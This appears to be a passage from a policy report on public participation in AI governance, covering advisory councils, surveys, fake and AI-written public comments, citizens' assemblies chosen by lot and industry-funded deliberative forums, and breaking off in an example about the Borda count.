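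The company went against its council's advice for several months, then ended up roughly where the council wanted. The council's warning may have helped, especially if it gave worried employees and investors something to cite. But investors can withhold money and employees can leave, so their objections might have been enough on their own.

Many survey participants had supported erotica for adults, which the council opposed. When the groups it consults disagree, a developer can follow whichever one supports its plans and still claim to have listened. It could avoid this by deciding beforehand whose view should prevail on each kind of question.

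Older councils had similar limits. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise on AI ethics, including Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. Some people thought Google had appointed James to please conservatives in Washington, and others saw the petition as an attempt to exclude a viewpoint. Google could create and abolish the council without asking its members.

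Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more established ethics board. In 2019, the company took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. The board objected publicly. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned.

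Members of an advisory board can harm a company by objecting in public or resigning. The threat works best when members do not depend on the company and are free to explain why they left. It is hard to repeat, because the company can replace members who resign with people less likely to object.

### A seat won by a lawsuit

Outsiders can also pressure a company to give them an advisory role. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In August 2025, as part of a settlement, Meta made him an adviser on ideological and political bias in its AI.

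Starbuck had a legitimate complaint, since the chatbot's claims were false and damaging. But an apology, compensation and better fact-checking would have addressed it. His new role covered a much broader subject, on which his political opponents have equally strong views. Meta gave him the role to settle a lawsuit, a reason unrelated to expertise or to a fair balance of opinion.

Meta may have been a willing partner. Two weeks before the settlement, President Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models free of ideological bias, so the company had its own reasons to be seen consulting a conservative critic. The appointment gave Starbuck access and perhaps influence. Calling this capture would also require evidence that his advice changed how Meta's models behave, and that the public was worse off as a result.

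### Should participants have more power?

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, his parents can sue the company but not the thousand people who answered its survey. OpenAI also pointed out that participants judged each answer in isolation. Someone who ranked an erotic story highly had not been asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. Tailored political messages raise a similar difficulty, because one may be harmless while a million could distort an election. The thousand participants also all read English, and a third lived in one country, so they poorly represent everyone who uses ChatGPT.

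These arguments justify a veto for the developer better than they justify the rest of its control. If participants had not weighed the risks to children, OpenAI could have described the risks and asked them again. Its expert council had considered those risks, and the company went ahead anyway. Legal responsibility also doesn't explain why a developer must choose every question, since asking people about advertising in a chatbot exposes nobody to a lawsuit.

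Critics object that consulting people without giving them power lends legitimacy to decisions the company would have made anyway. Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. She ranked forms of participation on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism because those consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's experiment both count as consultation on her scale. A council like OpenAI's is one rung higher, at what she called placation, in which the powerful appoint a few outsiders as advisers but keep the right to decide.

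OpenAI partly shares the concern. It called greater legitimacy a key goal of the survey and warned that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough of it. But its announcement led with the finding that people "largely agree with the Spec". A reader who saw only that line might not realise that OpenAI had chosen the questions or that it had used its own model to measure the agreement.

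The critics' argument depends on the claim that consultation makes people trust a developer more than they should. Researchers could test this by giving one group a plain description of OpenAI's rules, a second group the same description plus the 80% figure, and a third group all of that plus an account of who chose the questions and made the decisions. If the second group trusted OpenAI more than the other two did, the critics would be right about the effect of the 80% figure, and fuller disclosure would be a remedy. If trust hardly differed between the groups, consultation would be doing less harm than the critics fear, and also less good for OpenAI's reputation.

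Consultation can be useful even when the people consulted have no power over the decision. OpenAI learned that its rule on political content was unclear, and Anthropic learned that the public wanted more emphasis on accessibility than its constitution gave. Consultation helps most when a developer has overlooked something it would gladly fix, but achieves little on its own when the public wants something the developer does not.

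### Can a body without power be captured?

A developer can capture a council even if the council only gives advice and has no power over the developer's decisions about its product, because other people may rely on that advice. Suppose a developer fills a council with sympathetic experts, shows them only favourable data, and cites their approval to persuade a legislature to drop a rule protecting children. If the developer does so repeatedly, it has captured the council.

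OpenAI's council does not fit this description in the case of erotica. All eight members opposed a feature that the chief executive had announced, so the company had not captured their advice on that subject. The weakness was in the last of the seven steps, where the developer accepts or refuses the result.

Corrupted advice and ignored advice need different remedies. Independence rules and balanced appointments can protect a council's advice from the company that receives it, but they would not have helped a council that was already independent and that the company could ignore. A developer may even find it easier to ignore honest advisers than to corrupt them, as long as their objections stay private. The public learned of this council's warning through the press.

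### Ways to bind a developer

Proposals to give outsiders more power range from small duties to a full transfer of authority. In 2024, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed a scale of "democracy levels" for AI, which ranks organisations by how much of their decision-making they have handed to a public process. Most developers would rank near the bottom, but at several intermediate levels they could still refuse a dangerous change.

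The mildest limit on a developer's control is a duty to publish its reasons. Meta already accepts a version of this for its social networks. In 2020 it set up an Oversight Board, which it funds through a trust, to review its decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on those posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's broader policy recommendations within 60 days. An AI developer could make the same promise to respond to its council and its survey participants.

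Published reasons would also help outsiders detect bias in a developer's decisions. Suppose that over several years a developer refused 18 of 20 popular proposals that would have cost it revenue, but only 4 of 20 that would not. Each refusal might look sensible on its own, but the pattern would suggest that the developer was deciding based on revenue. The developer could answer that the costly proposals were worse, so outsiders would need to read the reasons as well as count the refusals.

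Another step is to let outsiders choose some of the questions. PDIS, a Taiwanese government team that works on digital participation, describes an earlier project with OpenAI in which 1,000 American survey participants helped set the agenda for an online forum. For a survey like the one in 2025, a university or consumer group could write half the prompts, and OpenAI could report the agreement for each half separately. If the two figures were 80% and 60%, readers would know how much the choice of questions mattered.

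A developer could also ask participants to vote on the final wording. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a popular change from an unpopular one. Participants would see the developer's objections before voting, so the developer could no longer argue that they had failed to consider the trade-offs, though it might still disagree with how they weighed them.

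A promise to follow other people's decisions binds a developer only on the questions it covers. Meta had agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but kept the power to change its content rules. In January 2025, it loosened its rules on hateful content and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure. An AI developer could likewise promise to follow the results of a survey on its chatbot's tone while deciding by itself whether to sell erotica.

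Binding power would also make these bodies more attractive to outside interests. A lobby gains little by influencing a survey that the developer can ignore. If two-thirds support obliged OpenAI to rewrite a rule on political content, a campaign group would have good reason to get its supporters among the thousand participants. The more firmly a developer commits to following the results, the more it would need to protect the process from organised groups and from its own influence.

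## Can organized groups dominate an open public consultation?

A convenor can choose whom to consult or let anyone answer. Because taking part costs everyone about the same, an open call favors those with the most at stake, even though it looks fairer for leaving nobody out. Suppose a careful response to a proposed testing rule takes $4,000 of work. A developer that would lose $10 million under the rule should write one if it has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the outcome. Most users have too little at stake to do the same, as Olson's theory predicts.

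Many people comment anyway, often because a campaign has asked them to and made it easy. Marcum and Paine (*How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026) counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the website that most US federal agencies use for consultations. The average rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, and a few proposals with huge organised responses accounted for much of the total. So a group may dominate a consultation either with expert material or with a large number of comments.

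### Who supplies the evidence on AI rules?

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 US federal consultations on AI. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments, then compared each type of commenter with businesses, adjusting for comment length.

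| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*\* Not significantly different from businesses.*

Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

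That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but Wagner worried about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. If a company sends 60 pages and a charity sends six, the company can cite half as many sources per page and still give the agency five times as many to check. Trade associations, which also speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Companies may leave the legal arguments to their trade associations.

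Evidence that a company withholds also does not appear in its citations. A developer's most persuasive evidence may be an unpublished figure from its own tests, which needs no citation. The study did not measure whether the agencies acted on anything they read.

### What happens to short comments and form letters?

Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 for being under two pages long. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of those. The researchers also removed mass campaigns, in which many people send the same or nearly the same letter. These exclusions make sense in a study of evidence, but because of them the study cannot show whether organised campaigns dominated the consultation.

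Removing near-duplicate letters can hide how many people object. In one pair, the first letter came from an artist in the animation industry and the second from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both writers complained, in almost the same words, that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. They may well be two real people who started from the same template. An agency could learn their argument from either letter, but it would need both to count how many artists object.

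The EPA often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. A body that sets AI norms could do the same and publish the number of senders beside each letter. Its members would have less to read, and people who lacked the time or confidence to write their own letter would still be counted. But this works only on letters that look alike, so it would group the letters from an honest petition and miss a campaign that uses AI to word each letter differently.

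### Do business comments change the rules?

Marcum and Paine point out that the law governing US federal rules does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. According to the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the public tends to see commenting as voting, whereas regulators value comments only for technical information. Judging comments by their reasoning rather than their number protects an agency from floods of identical letters, but it favours whoever can afford specialists.

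In older fields, the groups that dominate consultations have usually been companies. Wagner and two co-authors studied 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms had submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. The AI consultations may look different because many of them asked broad questions, on which a university has as much to say as a developer. If later ones ask about the details of a particular test, companies could submit a larger share of the comments.

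Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments influenced the content of the final rules, and that this influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of bias toward business.

A larger study supports the same conclusion, though it concerns lobbying at a later stage. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed before publication. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

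Other research suggests that agencies often acknowledge a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argued that agencies cite comments partly to defend themselves in court.

Large numbers of participants alone seem to achieve little. Earlier work cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass campaigns had hardly any measurable influence on final rules. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found that lobbying coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Public interest coalitions ran most of the mass campaigns.

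These findings don't prove capture, since businesses may have written better comments. They also concern agencies that courts can force to answer serious objections. A developer that runs its own consultation has no such duty, so it is freer to ignore technical arguments, whether they come from companies or anyone else.

Judging comments by the reasons they give works well for technical questions, such as whether a proposed test is feasible. It works less well for questions such as whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion. A parent who writes "I don't want a machine telling my son what to believe" cites no evidence but still tells the convenor something relevant. To find out how many parents agree, the convenor would do better to ask people selected at random than to count responses to an open call.

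### Charities that sound like their donors

Convenors often count on civil society groups to balance companies. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues tested how independent these groups are in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021). They started with 1,397 large American companies and traced the grants that the companies' charitable foundations made to non-profits. They matched these grants with comments that the companies and the non-profits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016.

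| Outcome | Difference associated with a recent grant |
|---|---|
| Non-profit comments on the same rule as the company | 76% more likely |
| Similarity between their two comments | 0.06 standard deviations higher |
| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's discussion of the final rule | 0.16 standard deviations higher |
| Agency names the company in that discussion | 33% more often |

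A recent grant is one made in the same year as the comment or the year before. The first two results compare the same company and non-profit at different times, so a permanent shared interest cannot explain them. The last two compare companies that commented on the same rule, only some of which had made a recent grant to a non-profit that also commented.

The 76% increase starts from a very low base. In an average year, 0.175% of all possible pairs of a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule, and a recent grant raised that to about 0.31%. The increase in similarity between their comments could be due to chance, and it is small: it would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The agency results are also better evidence that agencies paid attention to comments than that the comments influenced them, since Love found that agencies often cite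 comments they reject.

The pattern could arise because non-profits change what they say in return for money, or because companies fund non-profits that already agree with them just when that support would be useful. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, but they describe cases that fit the first. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light. In 2014, the conference filed comments with the state regulator that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. Its director later said the money had clearly depended on supporting the company.

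Counting comments from civil society can mislead a convenor even if no charity changes its mind. Suppose 100 charities support a weaker testing rule and 100 oppose it, and each has a 10% chance of finding the time to comment. The convenor would receive about ten comments from each side. If developers gave all the supporters grants that made them 76% more likely to comment, about 18 supporters would comment, against ten opponents. About 64% of the comments would then favor the weaker rule, even though the charities were evenly split.

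Nobody appears to have repeated the study for AI. The link between grants and comments tended to be stronger in industries dominated by a few large firms, which suggests AI would be at risk. An AI consultation should therefore ask every organisation who funds it and publish the answer beside its comment. Disclosure excludes nobody, unlike a ban on groups that take company money. The disclosure would have to cover more than foundation grants, because Bertrand and colleagues could not trace gifts made directly by companies or their executives.

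### Comments from people who never wrote them

Some organised groups invent supporters. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The proposal to repeal them drew more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

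A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The companies it hired copied names and addresses they already held and said these people had agreed to take part. Internal documents showed that the campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but three of the hired firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

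Many comments in favour of net neutrality were also fake. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and another 1.6 million came from an unknown source. The totals were therefore almost useless as a measure of public opinion. The industry's campaign may not have changed the decision, because the chairman had proposed the repeal himself.

A false total can still mislead people outside the agency. Until September 2026, a flaw in regulations.gov let one person add hundreds of thousands to the number of comments displayed for a proposal. Reporters wrote that a proposed rule on federal grants had attracted 500,000 comments, but Marcum and Haddad put the true figure at just over 164,000. A developer that displayed a running total for its own consultation could mislead the press in the same way, even if its staff ignored the number.

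### Did AI write the comments?

Generative AI makes it easy to give every fake comment its own wording, but the reported cases are less clear than their headlines suggest. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted seven to five to reject rules that would have phased down gas heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a firm that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform.

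Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. The consultant who ran the campaign also credited it with changing the outcome. But almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the vote.

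Nobody has established how many of the comments were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the firm offers it to clients.

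Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also denied sending comments submitted in their names against air quality rules. The comments came from a campaign run by another firm that advertises AI tools, but again it is unclear whether AI wrote them.

A case from July 2026 has stronger signs of AI writing. The US government had proposed that transgender people state their sex assigned at birth on firearm paperwork. Near the end of the consultation, daily comments rose from roughly 1,000 to more than 1,800, and Assigned Media found that nearly all the comments in the surge showed signs of AI writing. Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026) summarises these reports, but despite its headline, nobody has identified the sender.

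Whether a real person chose to send a comment matters more than whether AI wrote it. Someone with a real complaint may use a chatbot because they write poorly or are working in a second language. A convenor that rejected everything that sounded like AI would exclude some of the people an open call is supposed to reach.

### Whom do identity checks shut out?

The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Checking that every comment comes from a different, real person would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality. It would not stop a company from paying real people to comment. It also would not stop a campaign from mobilising its members, which is legitimate.

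Identity checks also keep out real people. Some have no passport or driving licence, and others won't give one to an AI company. An employee who knows that a developer hid a bad test result, or a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, might comment only if their name stays secret.

These losses can distort the result. Suppose 1,000 real people want to comment, 200 of them under 20, and an identity check turns away half of the young people but nobody else. Young people's share of the comments falls from 20% to 11%. If the consultation is about how chatbots should treat teenagers, the check has removed many of the people who know most about it.

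A convenor could reduce the damage by counting only people whose identity an independent organisation had confirmed, without passing their names to the developer. It would still read anonymous submissions for their evidence and arguments. A thousand fake copies of a good argument would then have no more effect than one.

### Surveys that AI can answer

AI may supply some of the answers even in surveys such as OpenAI's, where the company recruits participants instead of issuing an open call. Most online surveys depend on people who sign up to answer questions for money, and some of those people may let AI answer for them. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated participants. He estimated that it could complete a survey for about five cents. His experiment shows that the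 usual checks can fail, but it did not measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI.

A few fake participants could reverse a close result. If 520 of 1,000 real participants support a rule, 41 fake opponents would create a majority against it. Requiring two-thirds support makes it harder to force a rule through but easier to block one. If 600 of the 1,000 support the rule, a lobby would need 200 fake supporters to reach two thirds, but if 670 support it, six fake opponents would bring support below that level.

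In surveys about AI, the fake participants may also favour the norms that developers have already taught their models. Suppose real people agree with a developer's model specification 75% of the time and AI respondents agree 95% of the time. If a fifth of the participants are AI, the survey will report 79% agreement. The developer would then mistake part of the effect of its own training for public opinion, even though nobody had set out to deceive it. There is no sign that this happened in OpenAI's survey, but it would be worth checking whether AI respondents raised its figure of about 80%.

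The convenor could check the online results by putting the same questions to a smaller group in person. With 1,000 people online and 200 in a room, a gap of more than about eight percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap could arise because AI had answered part of the online survey, or because the two methods had reached different kinds of people. Meeting in person excludes some people, such as carers and those who live far away, unless the convenor pays for travel and care or visits them at home.

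## Does choosing participants by lot keep out lobbies and elites?

In an open call, the people with the most at stake volunteer, and on an appointed panel, the convenor chooses the members. Selection by lot, also called sortition, chooses participants at random instead. Ancient Athens filled public offices this way. Many governments now use it for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people spend several days hearing evidence and discussing a policy before making recommendations.

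### Two draws, with volunteering in between

Organisers first invite people or households picked at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer, with quotas that make the group match the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues studied the draw for Climate Assembly UK in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered and 110 got a seat. The share who volunteer for such assemblies is usually between 2% and 5%.

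The first draw, which decides who is invited, is a serious obstacle to a lobby. If a campaign group has 10,000 members in a country of 60 million, and 60,000 people are invited at random, only about ten members will get an invitation. Even if all ten volunteer, they can expect less than one seat between them. In an open consultation, all 10,000 could comment.

But a low acceptance rate brings back self-selection. Suppose AI enthusiasts are a fifth of the population, and 10% of them accept the invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Of 60,000 people invited, 1,200 enthusiasts and 960 others volunteer, so enthusiasts make up 56% of the volunteers.

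Quotas would correct this if the keen group were one that organisers balance for, such as people with degrees, but they correct much less of it when the group shares an attitude that organisers didn't ask about. Suppose 40% of the population have degrees, and 32% of people with degrees are enthusiasts, compared with 12% of people without. Balancing the assembly by education would lower the enthusiasts' expected share of seats only from 56% to 52%. Volunteers do usually differ from the public in ideology as well as demographics, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). Separate quotas for women and for young people also don't guarantee a fair number of young women.

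Organisers can ask volunteers directly about their attitude to the topic, as Climate Assembly UK did. People who were "not at all concerned" about climate change were entitled to six or seven of the 110 seats, but only four of the 1,715 volunteers gave that answer. Flanigan and colleagues concluded that the organisers should have sent many more invitations.

Quotas based on attitudes are also easy to cheat, because volunteers report their own traits, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains. Organisers can check a person's age or address, but not how worried they are about climate change. Volunteers for the climate assembly had a 6% chance of a seat on average, but anyone who claimed to be unconcerned would have been almost certain of one. If the ten campaigners in the earlier example had all made that claim, they would have competed with four honest volunteers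 for those six or seven seats, and won four or five of them on average.

### Are randomly chosen members hard to buy?

Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, gives three reasons that choosing members by lot protects a body from powerful interests. Nobody can pack it with allies. Members who serve once and return to their ordinary jobs have no political career for a company to advance. They are also less likely to share the outlook of the officials and experts who usually sit on such bodies, which reduces cultural capture. A company could still try cash or threats, but Bagg thinks these are easier to police than the prospect of a good job. But a lottery also prevents choosing people for good reasons, such as their knowledge of the subject.

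The point about careers applies strongly to AI because a developer has little use for most retired nurses or bus drivers. Rewarding one with a job would cost the developer more, on balance, than hiring a machine learning expert, and it would look suspicious.

Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, argue that members chosen by lot have no voters to answer to. A politician who favors a lobby for personal gain may lose the next election, but these members will leave office whatever they do. If a trade group became known for rewarding members after they leave office, current members would have a reason to please it. Harsh penalties might deter this but would also discourage cautious people from serving, which would make the members less typical of the public. Changing the length of service doesn't solve the problem either, because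 members who serve for years have time to build relationships with lobbyists, while those who serve briefly depend on officials for information.

Landa and Pevnick were mainly discussing legislatures chosen by lot, which would have far more power than any AI assembly so far. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people discusses an issue and then answers a survey. Landa and Pevnick accept that interest groups have had little incentive to interfere with these polls, because the results aren't binding. Elections are also the wrong comparison for most AI bodies, since voters don't choose the members of a company's expert council. The objection would matter more if a developer promised to obey an assembly that met every year.

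A lobby can also influence the public before the draw. Landa and Pevnick expect that energy companies would try to shape people's views of climate change under any system, and a random sample would reflect any resulting shift in those views. AI developers have an additional way to influence the public, because their chatbots already answer questions from many of the people who might be invited.

Bagg also worries about dependence on officials. Members with an open-ended task, such as writing laws, would need so much training that whoever provided it could steer them. He proposes citizen oversight juries that would meet for a few days or weeks and hear advocates for both sides. Each jury would answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a regulator had favoured a company over a defined public interest. People drawn by lot would have to serve, to limit self-selection.

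Such a jury could judge whether a developer had a good reason for rejecting its expert council's advice. It would be less suited to writing a model specification, because somebody would first have to choose which of thousands of questions the jury should answer.

### Who speaks and who persuades?

Members with equal votes may still have unequal influence. In American mock trials of the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues found that jurors with high-status occupations, such as business owners, talked more than labourers. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five people discuss how to redistribute income. Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when there were many women and the group decided by majority, or when there were few women and the group had to be unanimous.

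People who talk more do not necessarily win others over. Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined small-group discussions in 21 deliberative polls and found that groups did not regularly move towards the views of their more advantaged members. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, developed deliberative polling, so he had an interest in a favourable result. The finding may not apply to assemblies that write their own recommendations, since members of a deliberative poll give their final answers privately and don't have to agree on a text.

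Facilitators can change how a discussion develops. In a Finnish experiment, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) grouped people who had similar views on the status of the Swedish language. Opinions became more extreme in groups that talked freely, but not in groups with a facilitator and rules for discussion. Because those groups had both, the experiment doesn't show how much the facilitator contributed. A facilitator with enough authority to restrain a dominant speaker can also use it to cut off someone whose views are unwelcome.

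### A government's panel on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians met over three weekends. Petit and Oleart attended all three, and *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) describes a session on AI in defence. A participant pointed out that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and turned to someone else.

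The organisers had other ways to steer the panel. They asked how AI should develop in Europe, which risks and opportunities it brought, and what Europe should focus on over the next five years. Whether to develop AI at all was outside the panel's scope. Participants received no introductory briefing but got a list of suggested books and films, including books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart noted that critical voices from trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. The organisers thought participants had been too negative about AI in the early sessions, so they changed the selection of experts for the last weekend.

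The panel produced nine messages. Their economic proposals mainly favoured private investment, low taxes and partnerships between governments and companies, although the messages also mentioned risks 14 times. The ministry promised to pass the messages on to politicians, but the organisers also called the panel a message to society as a whole. The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met.

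Petit and Oleart argue that the panel served to build support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped. They have good evidence that the organisers steered the discussion, but not that this changed the result, because no similar panel heard different experts. They could also observe only the French-speaking working groups. Their account doesn't show that any company asked for the change of experts, so the steering looks like the work of the organisers rather than capture by industry.

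### The forums that AI companies pay for

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*. These include Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. Meta has held a series of community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Meta gives these details of the most recent ones:

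| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should treat users | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| November 2025 | Uses of AI agents (with other companies) | 503 | India, US |
| November 2025 | Privacy and rules for wearable devices | 550 | India, US |

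Polling firms help recruit a sample intended to represent each country, and participants can get internet access and childcare if they need them. Participants study briefing material that Meta develops with the Stanford lab and outside experts. Then they talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform moderated by AI, question a panel of experts, and retake the survey they took at the start.

BIT, a consultancy that helped run the 2023 forum, says Meta sponsored it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compared the participants with 1,108 people who answered the surveys but did not deliberate. This comparison helps separate the forum's effect from the effect of outside events, but it can't show whether the briefing was slanted, because everyone who deliberated received the same one.

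The 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, also involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies but does not say who paid for the forum. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the forum and announced a related round of its Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations on AI. Outside reviewers make a one-sided briefing less likely, but reviewers with no other role in the project would be more independent.

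Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. Companies had little reason to resist these findings, because such safeguards could also attract customers. One of the forum's two guiding questions was where users saw the most value in agents, which a company might also ask in market research. A harder question would have been whether an agent should be allowed to recommend a product because the seller has paid its developer. However, Meta does sometimes ask about power, and its forum on wearable devices asked who should decide the rules.

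The forums' effect on products is hard to trace. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports the findings but names no change that followed. In its June 2026 overview of all the forums, Meta gives one example of a new feature, a speech detection tool for its virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on the metaverse. The company says results can take time to influence decisions. Stanford's lab planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

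Deliberative polls on AI can also start from a public document instead of a company's questions. In October 2025, the same lab asked 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's AI law (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Samples of this size have margins of error of about 7 and 14 percentage points, so the poll could detect only large differences between Colorado and the country.

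### Participants serve once, but organisers return

Choosing members by lot makes it hard to handpick them or offer them a career, but someone still has to write the questions and find the experts. Unlike the members, that organiser may hope to work for the same client again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run forums with Meta since 2022. It also invited industry leaders to a July 2026 symposium on trust in AI and the obstacles to its adoption, according to the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the Belgian panel, lobbied the European Commission to hold a panel on technology and then worked on the Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds. There, Petit and Oleart saw the organisers play a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view.

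If an organiser hopes for repeat business, its client has the kind of influence that Laffont and Tirole described. A lobby that wanted to control an assembly would therefore do better to approach the organiser than 500 participants. This doesn't show that Stanford's lab has slanted a forum for Meta, and the lab's academic reputation gives it a strong reason not to.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly, independent of both developers and governments, on the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that evaluators working for developers cannot reassure rival companies or countries that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace. An assembly would face the same distrust if a developer or a government paid its organiser. It would need funding that neither could withdraw,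 and its members would need the right to call their own witnesses and add questions to the agenda.

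## Can the rule for combining opinions resist manipulation?

Even members whom nobody has handpicked, paid or misled can distort a decision by misreporting their opinions. Whether they benefit depends on the aggregation rule. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting.

In the Borda count, members rank the options and each option earns points according to its rank. The method is not strategyproof, which means a member can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Suppose three members are deciding what a chatbot does when a user asks for its opinion on abortion.

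| Member | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Give opinion | Summarise | Refuse | Change the subject |
| Ben | Refuse | Summarise | Change the subject | Give opinion |
| Cara | Refuse | Summarise | Change the subject | Give opinion |

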